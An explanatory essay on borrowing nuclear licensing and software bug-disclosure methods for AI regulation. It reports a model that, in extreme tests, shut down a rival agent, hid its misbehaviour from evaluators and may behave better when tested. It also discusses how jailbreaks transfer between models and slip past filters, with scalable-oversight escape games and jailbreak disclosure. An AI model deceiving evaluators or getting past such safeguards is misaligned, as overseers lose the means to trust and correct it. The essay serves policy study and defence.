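The operator has to prove that a reactor is safe, so the regulator can refuse a licence without showing that it is dangerous. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) explain in *Fission for Algorithms* that the operator needs separate authorisations as the project moves from site and design to construction, operation and dismantling. In 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned down an application from Oklo, a start-up backed by Sam Altman, because Oklo had not supplied enough information despite repeated requests.

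The best-known American safety figure is that a reactor should suffer severe core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. If all of the roughly 95 American reactors only just met it, the country could expect about one such accident a century. But the figure has limited legal force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy on safety goals did not include it, and an advisory committee proposed it the next year, according to NRC (1997). Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, called it a "subsidiary" objective and recommended that it stay one. NRC records show that the commission refused to make it a fundamental goal.

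The main American goals are that accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death, and that the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer. Travers cites a 1990 instruction that staff should use the goals to write regulations, not to decide on individual licences. To grant a licence, staff must find that the public has "adequate protection". They judge this from the plant's design, construction, maintenance and quality control, as well as from any estimate of risk.

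British licensing leaves more decisions to the operator. According to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a licence typically has 36 standard conditions, most of which set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it. One condition requires an adequate safety case, which the operator owns and must keep up to date. ONR can also set hold points, where the operator must stop work until ONR consents to the next step. The law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

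ONR gives its inspectors two numbers for each kind of risk. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) treats a chance above 1 in 100,000 a year as unacceptable. Below 1 in 10 million, inspectors should stop pressing for improvements. Between the two, they ask what else the operator could reasonably do. The numbers have no legal status, and inspectors use them mainly to decide where to focus.

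American utilities were already running dozens of reactors in 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first probabilistic risk assessment. Until then, regulators had mostly asked whether a plant could withstand a set of specified accidents and whether it had several barriers against a release of radiation. This history weakens the objection that AI shouldn't be licensed because nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from a model, since an AI regulator could also start with specified tests and add estimates of risk later.

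### A worked risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with an initiating event and follows what happens if each barrier works or fails. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing its outside electricity supply. It then needs at least one of two backup generators to keep cooling the core, and each generator fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent:

chance of core damage in a year = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

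Now suppose that 10% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each generator also has a 0.009 chance of failing for its own reasons, so:

chance of core damage in a year = 0.01 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0000108, or about 1 in 93,000

The accident is now almost 11 times as likely, although neither generator has become less reliable. A third generator would reduce the risk to 1 in 100 million if all failures were independent. If the same floods would disable it too, the risk would fall only from 1 in 93,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Moving one of the first two generators uphill would reduce the risk more. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

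The 1975 study, known as WASH-1400, used uncertain data on equipment reliability and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. Guerra and Khlaaf recount that the NRC moved away from it in 1979. That March, a series of minor equipment failures began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and turned off their most important safety system, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had rated this type of accident among the most probable.

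The accident restored the method's reputation because, although WASH-1400's totals were unreliable, tracing each sequence had found a weak spot. It also showed that an assessment had to cover the people running the plant, and regulators began to examine operators' training and safety culture, meaning whether an organisation consistently puts safety first and learns from its mistakes.

### What would fill the boxes for an AI model?

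For misuse of a model, the initiating event might be a serious attempt to get its help with a biological weapon. The barriers might be the model's training to refuse and a filter that checks its answers. An analyst could draw the same kind of diagram as for the reactor but would have much poorer data.

| What the analyst needs | Reactor | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the initiating event | Records of past power cuts | Number of people who seriously try, which is mostly unknown |
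| Failure rate of each barrier | Tests and maintenance records for many similar parts | Red-teaming results, limited to attacks the testers tried |
| Shared causes | Floods, fires, faulty maintenance | Jailbreaks that defeat several model safeguards |
| Resulting harm | Radiation doses and their effects | How much the model's answer adds to what the attacker could do anyway |

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year each make one serious attempt, and each barrier fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, someone succeeds about once a century. If 10% of failures share a cause, as with the generators, someone succeeds about every nine years. If each person also tries 100 differently worded requests, all with the same chance of success, about ten people succeed every year. In this example, repeated attempts raise the risk far more than the shared cause does. A company could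 limit repeated attempts by closing an account after a few suspicious requests, but a jailbreak posted online could work for everyone on the first attempt.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that most AI risks involve an adversary, whereas many risk management methods deal with accidents. An adversary looks for weak points in a system's defences, unlike a flood or other accidental hazard. Nuclear regulators also consider sabotage, but the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses a plant's security under a separate set of principles from its safety. An AI regulator could hardly separate safety from security, because many of the worst outcomes would begin with an attack.

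Model safeguards are also unlikely to fail independently. Guerra and Khlaaf cite research on attacks that work against one model after another, and conclude that attackers can bypass any guardrail. That conclusion is too pessimistic as an argument against guardrails, since a generator that sometimes fails is still worth having. But an attack that transfers between models could defeat several safeguards at once, as the flood did. If the filter is a language model trained on similar text, wording that gets past the main model may also get past the filter. Different kinds of barriers would help more, such as checking customers' identities or removing dangerous biology from the training data.

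The model itself may be the adversary. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described deliberately extreme tests in which its Mythos 5 model shut down a competing AI agent and hid its own bad behaviour from evaluators, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both could have the same fault. Unlike a generator, a model might also behave better when it is being tested, so its failure rate could be much lower in tests than in use.

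The exercise is still useful even if most of the numbers are guesses, because an analyst who has to draw the diagram must ask what could defeat two barriers at once. But it would be a mistake to multiply the results of separate safety tests and present the product as the risk of a catastrophe.

### Altman, the senators and Khlaaf

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards that included testing whether a model could do dangerous things, such as copy itself and escape.

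The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for an AI law that September. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents. This is close to the British approach of examining how an organisation controls its risks, and it does not depend on calculating the chance of disaster. The framework did not specify how safe a model would have to be, a question that nuclear regulators took decades to answer.

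In Time magazine the next month, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on both nuclear and AI systems, objected that AI companies invoked nuclear regulation for hypothetical future systems while resisting rules for the systems they were already selling. OpenAI, for instance, had lobbied the European Union not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. Nuclear operators, by contrast, need a licence for the reactors they already run.

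The companies could reply that stricter rules should wait for more dangerous models. Nuclear regulators accept a version of this, since ONR asks for a less detailed safety case where the risk is lower, but it still requires one. Licensing also takes practice, and a regulator that had never reviewed an ordinary model would be badly prepared for a dangerous one. Khlaaf's objection is therefore a reason to begin licensing sooner, and it does not weaken the case for borrowing nuclear methods.

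### Tegmark's Compton constant

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and destroy the world. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, had been willing to go ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million. In May 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark told the Guardian that AI companies should make the same kind of calculation before they build superintelligence. He called the probability that humans lose control of such an AI the "Compton constant" and put it at about 90%.

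The figure draws on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Tegmark and three MIT students. They studied whether a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one by having language models play four games, including a debate, a hunt for malicious code and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape control. They gave the models chess-style ratings, fitted curves to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed through a chain of AIs, each supervising a slightly stronger one. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first supervisor, the estimated success rate was 52% in the debate but only 9% in the escape game.

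The escape game's failure rate of about 91% is close to Tegmark's constant, but to treat that rate as the chance of losing control of the planet, Tegmark has to assume that companies will build superintelligence and rely on this kind of supervision, that much stronger systems will follow the same curves, and that the AI will use its freedom to take over. Each of these assumptions can be disputed. The physicists of the 1940s had a much firmer basis for their conclusion. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger.

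The demand that companies calculate the risk does not depend on Tegmark's 90% estimate. It is the same burden of proof that a reactor operator bears. ONR considers a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 too high for an accident that kills 100 people, so even if his estimate were a thousand times too high, no nuclear regulator would tolerate the remaining risk. But an estimate with so many uncertain steps could be off by more than a factor of a thousand. A company could also meet the demand by publishing a low estimate with equally weak support, so a regulator would have to review the reasoning as well as the result.

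### Amodei's three comparisons

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic goes beyond calls for openness and argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding regulation. He considers the best current models to be the rules for cars, drugs and, above all, aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees. He argues that the most powerful systems may later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity that could require harsher measures. In relations between countries, he writes, AI is already "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so".

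Under his plan, an independent body would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The plan goes further than President Trump's executive order on AI.

Amodei's proposal is also weaker than reactor licensing. Oklo's application failed because the company had not shown enough, whereas under Amodei's proposal the government would need to find that a model was too dangerous, and an inconclusive test might not be enough to stop it. The wording of the law would therefore matter. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for blocking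 a model. The draft would also have overridden significant parts of state law.

An essay can compare AI policy to reactor licensing, nuclear safeguards and deterrence without contradicting itself, because each addresses a different risk. Licensing is meant to prevent accidents at power stations, safeguards to keep uranium from being diverted to bombs, and deterrence to discourage states from using bombs they have already built. AI may likewise need one policy for accidents and another for rival states.

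The difficulty is that Amodei wants to act early on future AI when he discusses China, but not when he discusses regulating his own industry. He thinks "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely within a year or two if present trends continue, and he wants tighter controls on chips now to keep China from building one first. Yet in the same essay he writes of regulation that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves" and would design rules for the dangers visible today.

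Treating chip sales differently from domestic rules is partly defensible. Chips sold today will still be running when more powerful models arrive, so a government that waits for proof cannot undo the sale. Domestic rules written too early may force companies to spend time on the wrong precautions, which Amodei says happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. But he also says that Congress can take several years to act. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, Congress would already need to be discussing the stricter rules for that stage. Amodei could resolve this by asking Congress to pass those rules now and naming the test results that would bring them into force. In the essay, he writes only of "laying the foundations" for a faster response.

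Anthropic's interests also complicate the argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. Large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones. The aviation model lets Anthropic keep selling its products, while rules suited to bomb material probably would not.

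### Safety cases without a regulator

AI companies have begun to write documents like a nuclear operator's safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called the report the first document like a safety case that a developer had produced for a model. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

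METR has since become the closest thing the AI industry has to an inspector. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in early 2026 of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part, used internally. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied publicly that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A nuclear operator whose safety case got such a review from ONR would expect trouble with its licence, but METR had no power to take a model off the market.

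*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* describes the August report as 186 pages long, with a formal model of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". Those words are hard to compare with a reactor's frequencies because a reader cannot tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, which ONR would treat very differently. Still, giving a verbal rating may be more honest than giving a precise number that nobody has the data to support.

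METR reviewed the report in October. According to Zvi, it questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Under ONR's draft principles, a safety case's conclusions should follow logically from its arguments, so a nuclear inspector would not be satisfied with the right answer alone. AI companies replace their models with more capable ones every few months, so a method that happens to give the right answer for one model could be wrong about the next.

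A safety case may also become mere paperwork. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that its main purpose is to make the people responsible for a risk understand and control it, and they warn that companies would lose that benefit if they let AI write the documents. The warning applies especially to AI companies, which could have their own models draft the argument that those models are safe. ONR's draft principles ask operators to disclose where AI has substantially influenced a safety case, and an AI regulator could adopt that rule immediately.

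Good documents are also useful only if the company acts on them. Zvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a culture change. Nuclear regulators reached much the same view after Three Mile Island. Licensing gives them some leverage, since ONR will not grant a licence until the applicant has shown that its organisation can manage safety.

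### Did regulation stifle nuclear power?

Opponents of licensing argue that nuclear regulators prevented a few deaths from accidents but allowed many more from air pollution. The NRC approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, while American utilities kept burning coal, whose pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. On this view, strict licensing of AI could do similar harm, possibly unnoticed by the people affected, by delaying new medicines.

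Critics often say that two principles of radiation protection together give regulators a reason to demand one more precaution, however small the remaining risk. The first, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, so no dose is entirely safe. The second, the American equivalent of ALARP, requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump called both principles unscientific and told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

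Guerra and Khlaaf answer that the critics misunderstand ALARA, which requires operators to weigh further reductions in radiation doses against their cost and allows them to stop when the cost is unjustified. They accept that some operators or regulators may minimise doses regardless of cost, but would correct that practice and keep the principle. They add that many other things delay nuclear projects, such as the problems builders discover in the first reactor of any design, which is usually late and over budget. They credit the industry's good safety record to the rules that critics want to relax.

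The answer rebuts the claim that regulation alone stopped nuclear power. American utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. But the answer does not show that the rules were worth their full cost. Reactors could have a good safety record even if the rules were twice as strict as necessary, and Guerra and Khlaaf do not estimate how much cheaper reactors would have been under lighter rules. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges that people can disagree about what is "reasonable" when the law only sets a goal.

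Guerra and Khlaaf also point out that governments now cite the race for AI as a reason to relax nuclear rules, because data centres need electricity. The AI industry, whose leaders asked for nuclear-style oversight, has thus helped to weaken oversight of nuclear power. This suggests that an AI licensing agency would come under pressure to hurry whenever a rival country seemed to be catching up, though it does not refute the case for licensing.

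For AI, the speed of review may matter more than its strictness. AI Frontiers considers nuclear power a poor source of methods because its technology changes slowly. Rules that set goals, as Britain's do, can still apply when the technology changes, but a safety case then needs new evidence. Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and its August report covered Mythos 5, so the company would have a newer model before a review as long as the NRC's 18 months was finished. A regulator could save time by licensing the company once and using hold points only for large jumps in capability. It would still have to judge each new safety case within weeks, and METR's review of a single section of the February report did not appear until May.

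## Reporting and fixing flaws in AI models like software bugs

Licensing is meant to catch a model's faults before anyone can use it. The software industry relies much more on fixing flaws after release. Companies sell programs they know contain flaws, outsiders find some of them, and the companies send out repairs. Several groups of researchers want AI companies to handle faults in their models the same way. The system works for software because outsiders notice flaws the maker missed, and the maker can usually fix a flaw once it knows about it. Outsiders also find faults in AI models, but it is much less clear that the companies can fix them.

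### How software companies came to accept bug reports

In November 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread across the early internet and brought thousands of computers to a halt. The US Defense Department then funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), to take reports of vulnerabilities and pass them to the affected companies. During the 1990s researchers complained that companies left these reports unaddressed for months or years, because a flaw that stayed secret did them no harm. Many researchers began to publish flaws in full on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, sometimes with working attack code. Companies objected that this helped criminals, and some threatened to sue.

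The compromise was coordinated disclosure, which gives the company a deadline to prepare a repair. The researcher will normally publish at the deadline whether or not the repair is ready, so the company has a reason not to delay. CERT/CC adopted a standard deadline of 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has generally allowed 90 days. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure made companies release repairs much faster.

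Security products once used different names for the same flaw, so an administrator could not easily tell whether two warnings described the same problem. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given publicly known flaws standard ID numbers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates their severity from 0 to 10, which helps administrators decide what to repair first. Companies also pay outsiders to report flaws, under schemes called bug bounties. Netscape offered one for its web browser in 1995, but Microsoft did not offer one until 2013.

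Legal protection for security researchers took longer to develop. Testing someone else's system can look like breaking into it, and the main US hacking law has no explicit exception for people who mean well. Many companies now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

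### One report for every developer

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT, Ruth Appel of Stanford and 32 colleagues proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI. It covers "flaws", a broader term than vulnerabilities, because a model can give a user bad mental health advice even when no attacker is involved. Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a researcher would fill in a standard report describing the system, how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it violates and how often the bad output appears.

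Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal under which developers would pay bounties for flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken the developers' rules. The proposal would also protect researchers from losing their accounts. Many developers' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, so ordinary testing can breach them.

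The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. Like software products that contain the same code, AI models built separately by rival companies can share a flaw, because the companies use similar data and methods. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

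Some of the same researchers launched a reporting website, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. Users answer six questions and can then choose who receives the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that without such a site, a researcher warning a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms. At its launch the site was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It connects to CERT/CC, whose experts will review reports and contact other affected companies where necessary, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

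### Evidence that the present system fails

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Three of the 11 companies that took a position on jailbreaks accepted reports of them, whereas all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it.

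These figures somewhat overstate the neglect, because a company may accept reports that its policy does not mention. For instance, the company behind the coding tool Cursor fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own programs by feeding instructions to the tool's AI, although its policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities. But a researcher cannot know in advance whether a company will accept such a report, and may decide that reporting is not worth the legal risk. Only 18% of the policies that did not mention AI included a safe harbour, compared with 67% of those that did.

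Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers also found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably had the same flaw. These findings show that reporting a serious flaw is harder than it needs to be, but they don't show how many go unreported, which nobody can count directly.

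### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe their own attempts to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request. The email included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. Google told users to report such problems inside its products, but the forms had no place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

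OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed. It is unclear whether researchers may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Software researchers, by contrast, traditionally agreed to stay silent for a few months. Anthropic now has a more open programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking, so the stricter terms are avoidable.

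Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to relax these agreements and publish their standards for grading jailbreaks. Anthropic has already published a severity scale for jailbreaks involving hacking. For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, check who sent them and grade them on a common scale. It would alert all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the companies a limited time to fix the flaw. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the companies, and report how long each model took to fix.

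The clearinghouse could also weaken a company's legal incentive to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue them. If the clearinghouse already had a dated copy of the report, ignoring it would protect the company much less.

The plan also has weaknesses. The companies would pay the body that graded them, and the body's collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids the risk of theft by storing no reports by default, but a body that grades jailbreaks has to keep them at least for a while. The body would also need skilled staff at a time when software's own reporting system is struggling with a surge of reports, partly because AI now finds so many vulnerabilities.

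### Heartbleed and a jailbreak compared

The Heartbleed vulnerability, discovered in 2014, was in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A visitor's computer could send the server a short message and ask for it back. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. Someone who sent one letter and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back the letter and whatever came after it in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

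Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets three companies' models to help make a dangerous chemical in 2% of attempts.

| Stage | Heartbleed | The jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Send the false length to any unrepaired server | Make enough attempts to see a 2% failure |
| Assign to a product | OpenSSL 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f | Three companies' models, in versions that users may be unable to identify |
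| Score | 7.5 out of 10 | Arguably 0 out of 10 |
| Repair | Add a check on the length | Retrain the model or add a filter |
| Confirm | Send the false length again | Make hundreds more attempts, then try new wordings |

If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). The engineer would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker with a script could make that many in minutes. Piao and colleagues quote Meta's exclusion of AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". That rule would be sensible for most software, but it could exclude this jailbreak. Longpre and Appel's form is better suited to such flaws because it has reporters state how often the bad output appears.

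It is also unclear what should get the CVE number. The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic" that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, according to guidance from the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation. Nvidia argues that CVE numbers should generally go to flaws in the software around a model, and that a model's statistical behaviour does not meet the definition. A working group told the CVE Board in October 2025 that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than the models themselves. The existing system already works for those problems, such as Cursor's, but the jailbreak in the example does not come from a faulty application.

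The scoring system has a more basic difficulty. For a flaw like Heartbleed, version 3.1 of CVSS adds a figure for impact to one for ease of attack:

score = impact + ease of attack = 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

The impact figure measures loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Heartbleed exposed secrets, so it scored highly on confidentiality. The jailbreak reveals no private data, alters no files and leaves the service running, so on a strict reading its impact is zero. An impact of zero makes the whole score zero, however easy the attack is. A scale for jailbreaks has to measure harm to people outside the system, including how much the answer adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

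OpenSSL's developers could repair Heartbleed with a few lines of code because they knew which line was wrong. Jailbreaks can't be traced to a single line, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together. Retraining the model on examples of an attack may teach it to refuse those examples but not other versions of the attack. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Google said that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that repairs take years of research, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both views may be right, since a company can block one class quickly and still never be able to rule out new ones.

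To confirm the repair, the company has to repeat the attack many times. If 300 further attempts all fail, it can be about 95% confident that the success rate is now below 1%, but only for that wording. Software repairs can also block one attack and leave the program open to another. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI models on repairing software. In 92 of 524 tests, which were not independent of one another, a different attack succeeded after the first had been stopped.

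How a fix reaches users depends on where the model runs. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can protect every user at once, which most software makers can't do. Some servers remained vulnerable to the Heartbleed bug for years because nobody updated them. But nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Software makers can't recall old copies either, but most of their users want the fix because the flaw endangers them, whereas someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has good reason to keep the flawed version.

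This also weakens the case for publishing after a deadline. If a company misses the deadline for a software fix, its customers can at least stop using the program. The people at risk from a misused model are often not its customers and can do little to protect themselves, so publishing a working jailbreak would mainly help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms. That seems a sensible change to the software rule, and publishing figures on unfixed jailbreaks would still put some pressure on the company.

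### What red teaming lost on the way to AI

Red teaming comes from the armed forces. In American war games during the Cold War, a red team played the Soviet side so planners could see how an intelligent enemy might respond. The method later spread to computer networks. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team broke into Defense Department networks using publicly available tools. AI companies adopted the term for attempts to get harmful answers from their models.

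Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has dropped much of the method used in cybersecurity. A team testing a computer network first decides which attacker to imitate, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and defines that attacker's goals and resources. It also agrees with the network's owner on rules of engagement that set the targets, the permitted methods, and who will hear about the results. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported this preparatory stage, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component.

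A red team without a realistic attacker in mind may spend weeks on a jailbreak that produces only what anyone could find with a web search. It may also attack only the model, when a real intruder would choose the easiest target, perhaps a badly protected database behind the chatbot. Sinha and colleagues therefore want AI and cybersecurity red teams to merge, and they oppose separate disclosure centres for AI. Several of them work at the institute that runs CERT/CC, so they have a stake in extending the existing disclosure system, but their point about intruders is sound.

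A merger would not solve everything. A network team can prove it succeeded by copying a file it should not have been able to reach, but a team that gets a model to describe a pathogen needs a biologist to judge whether the answer would work. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting chemists and virologists. They accept that many AI flaws have no known fix, but point out that the same is true of some computer security flaws. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so companies block the known attacks and add more layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating each type of AI attack as a lasting weakness and each working example as a separate vulnerability, a distinction that security catalogues already make.

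### Can defenders get ahead?

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, think AI companies are repeating one of computer security's longest-running failures. Programs written in languages such as C can run an attacker's data as instructions or write it over other parts of memory. After decades of patches, errors in handling memory still account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The only lasting remedies are to use languages that prevent these errors or to prove mathematically that the code is correct.

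Language models have a similar weakness, because they read the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string. Williams-King and colleagues report that one simple phrase overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months. Attacks also take fewer resources than defences. A blogger can find a new jailbreak, while the company has to retrain and test its model, and the fix may not stop the next jailbreak. Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers design models for safety from the start instead of adding it after the main training.

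By their figures, professional code typically has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, so a program of 400,000 lines would have 6,000 to 20,000. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of that size and got the rate down to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four bugs in total.

Williams-King and colleagues favour mathematical guarantees for AI too, but the comparison with software is weaker here. A proof requires an exact statement of what the program must never do, such as write beyond the end of a list. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer, since the same chemistry may help one person with homework and another to cause harm.

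Even without such guarantees, some models are apparently much harder to break than others. A researcher who co-wrote the clearinghouse proposal found tens to hundreds of broad jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques, though Gleave's organisation has found such jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. The extra work needed to break the harder models may still deter a casual criminal, but probably not a state.

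### The Orange Book and certificates for AI

People report flaws through disclosure after a product is released, but governments have often wanted proof of security before they buy. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Stewart Baker traces this demand to the 1960s, when several people began to use one computer at the same time. Military and intelligence agencies needed to keep ordinary users away from classified data. Many experts thought the answer was to write security standards and test products against them. Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, calls the result "at best a partial success" and thinks the failures may show how AI standards will fare.

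The best-known attempt was the Defense Department's Orange Book of the 1980s, which graded computer systems from D, the lowest, to A1. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) reports that testing was expensive, only a few laboratories could do it, and the grades did not suit civilian buyers. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the government and computer companies invested heavily in the scheme and then largely abandoned it. In 1995 a version of Microsoft's Windows NT earned the middling grade C2, but only for a computer with no network connection, and most buyers wanted to connect theirs.

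A certificate for an AI model could easily have the same defects. It would apply to one version, tested with particular safeguards, and the company might change both within weeks. If every change required a new test, the company would have a reason to delay fixes. Few independent laboratories can test frontier models well.

But the Orange Book is weak evidence against standards in general. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, argues in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* that computer security progressed by turning good practice into adaptable standards. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires software makers to have a process for handling vulnerabilities. An AI regulator could likewise certify a company's process for handling flaws, based on whether outsiders can report them, how quickly the company responds, and whether it warns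 competitors. The certificate would stay valid when the company changed models, and an inspector could check the process by submitting a test report.

Reporting and fixing flaws after release would be of little use for open-weight models. Testing them before release matters most, even though in computer security such testing has a poorer record than fixing flaws later.

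## Claude Mythos and Fable: US controls on AI that can find software flaws

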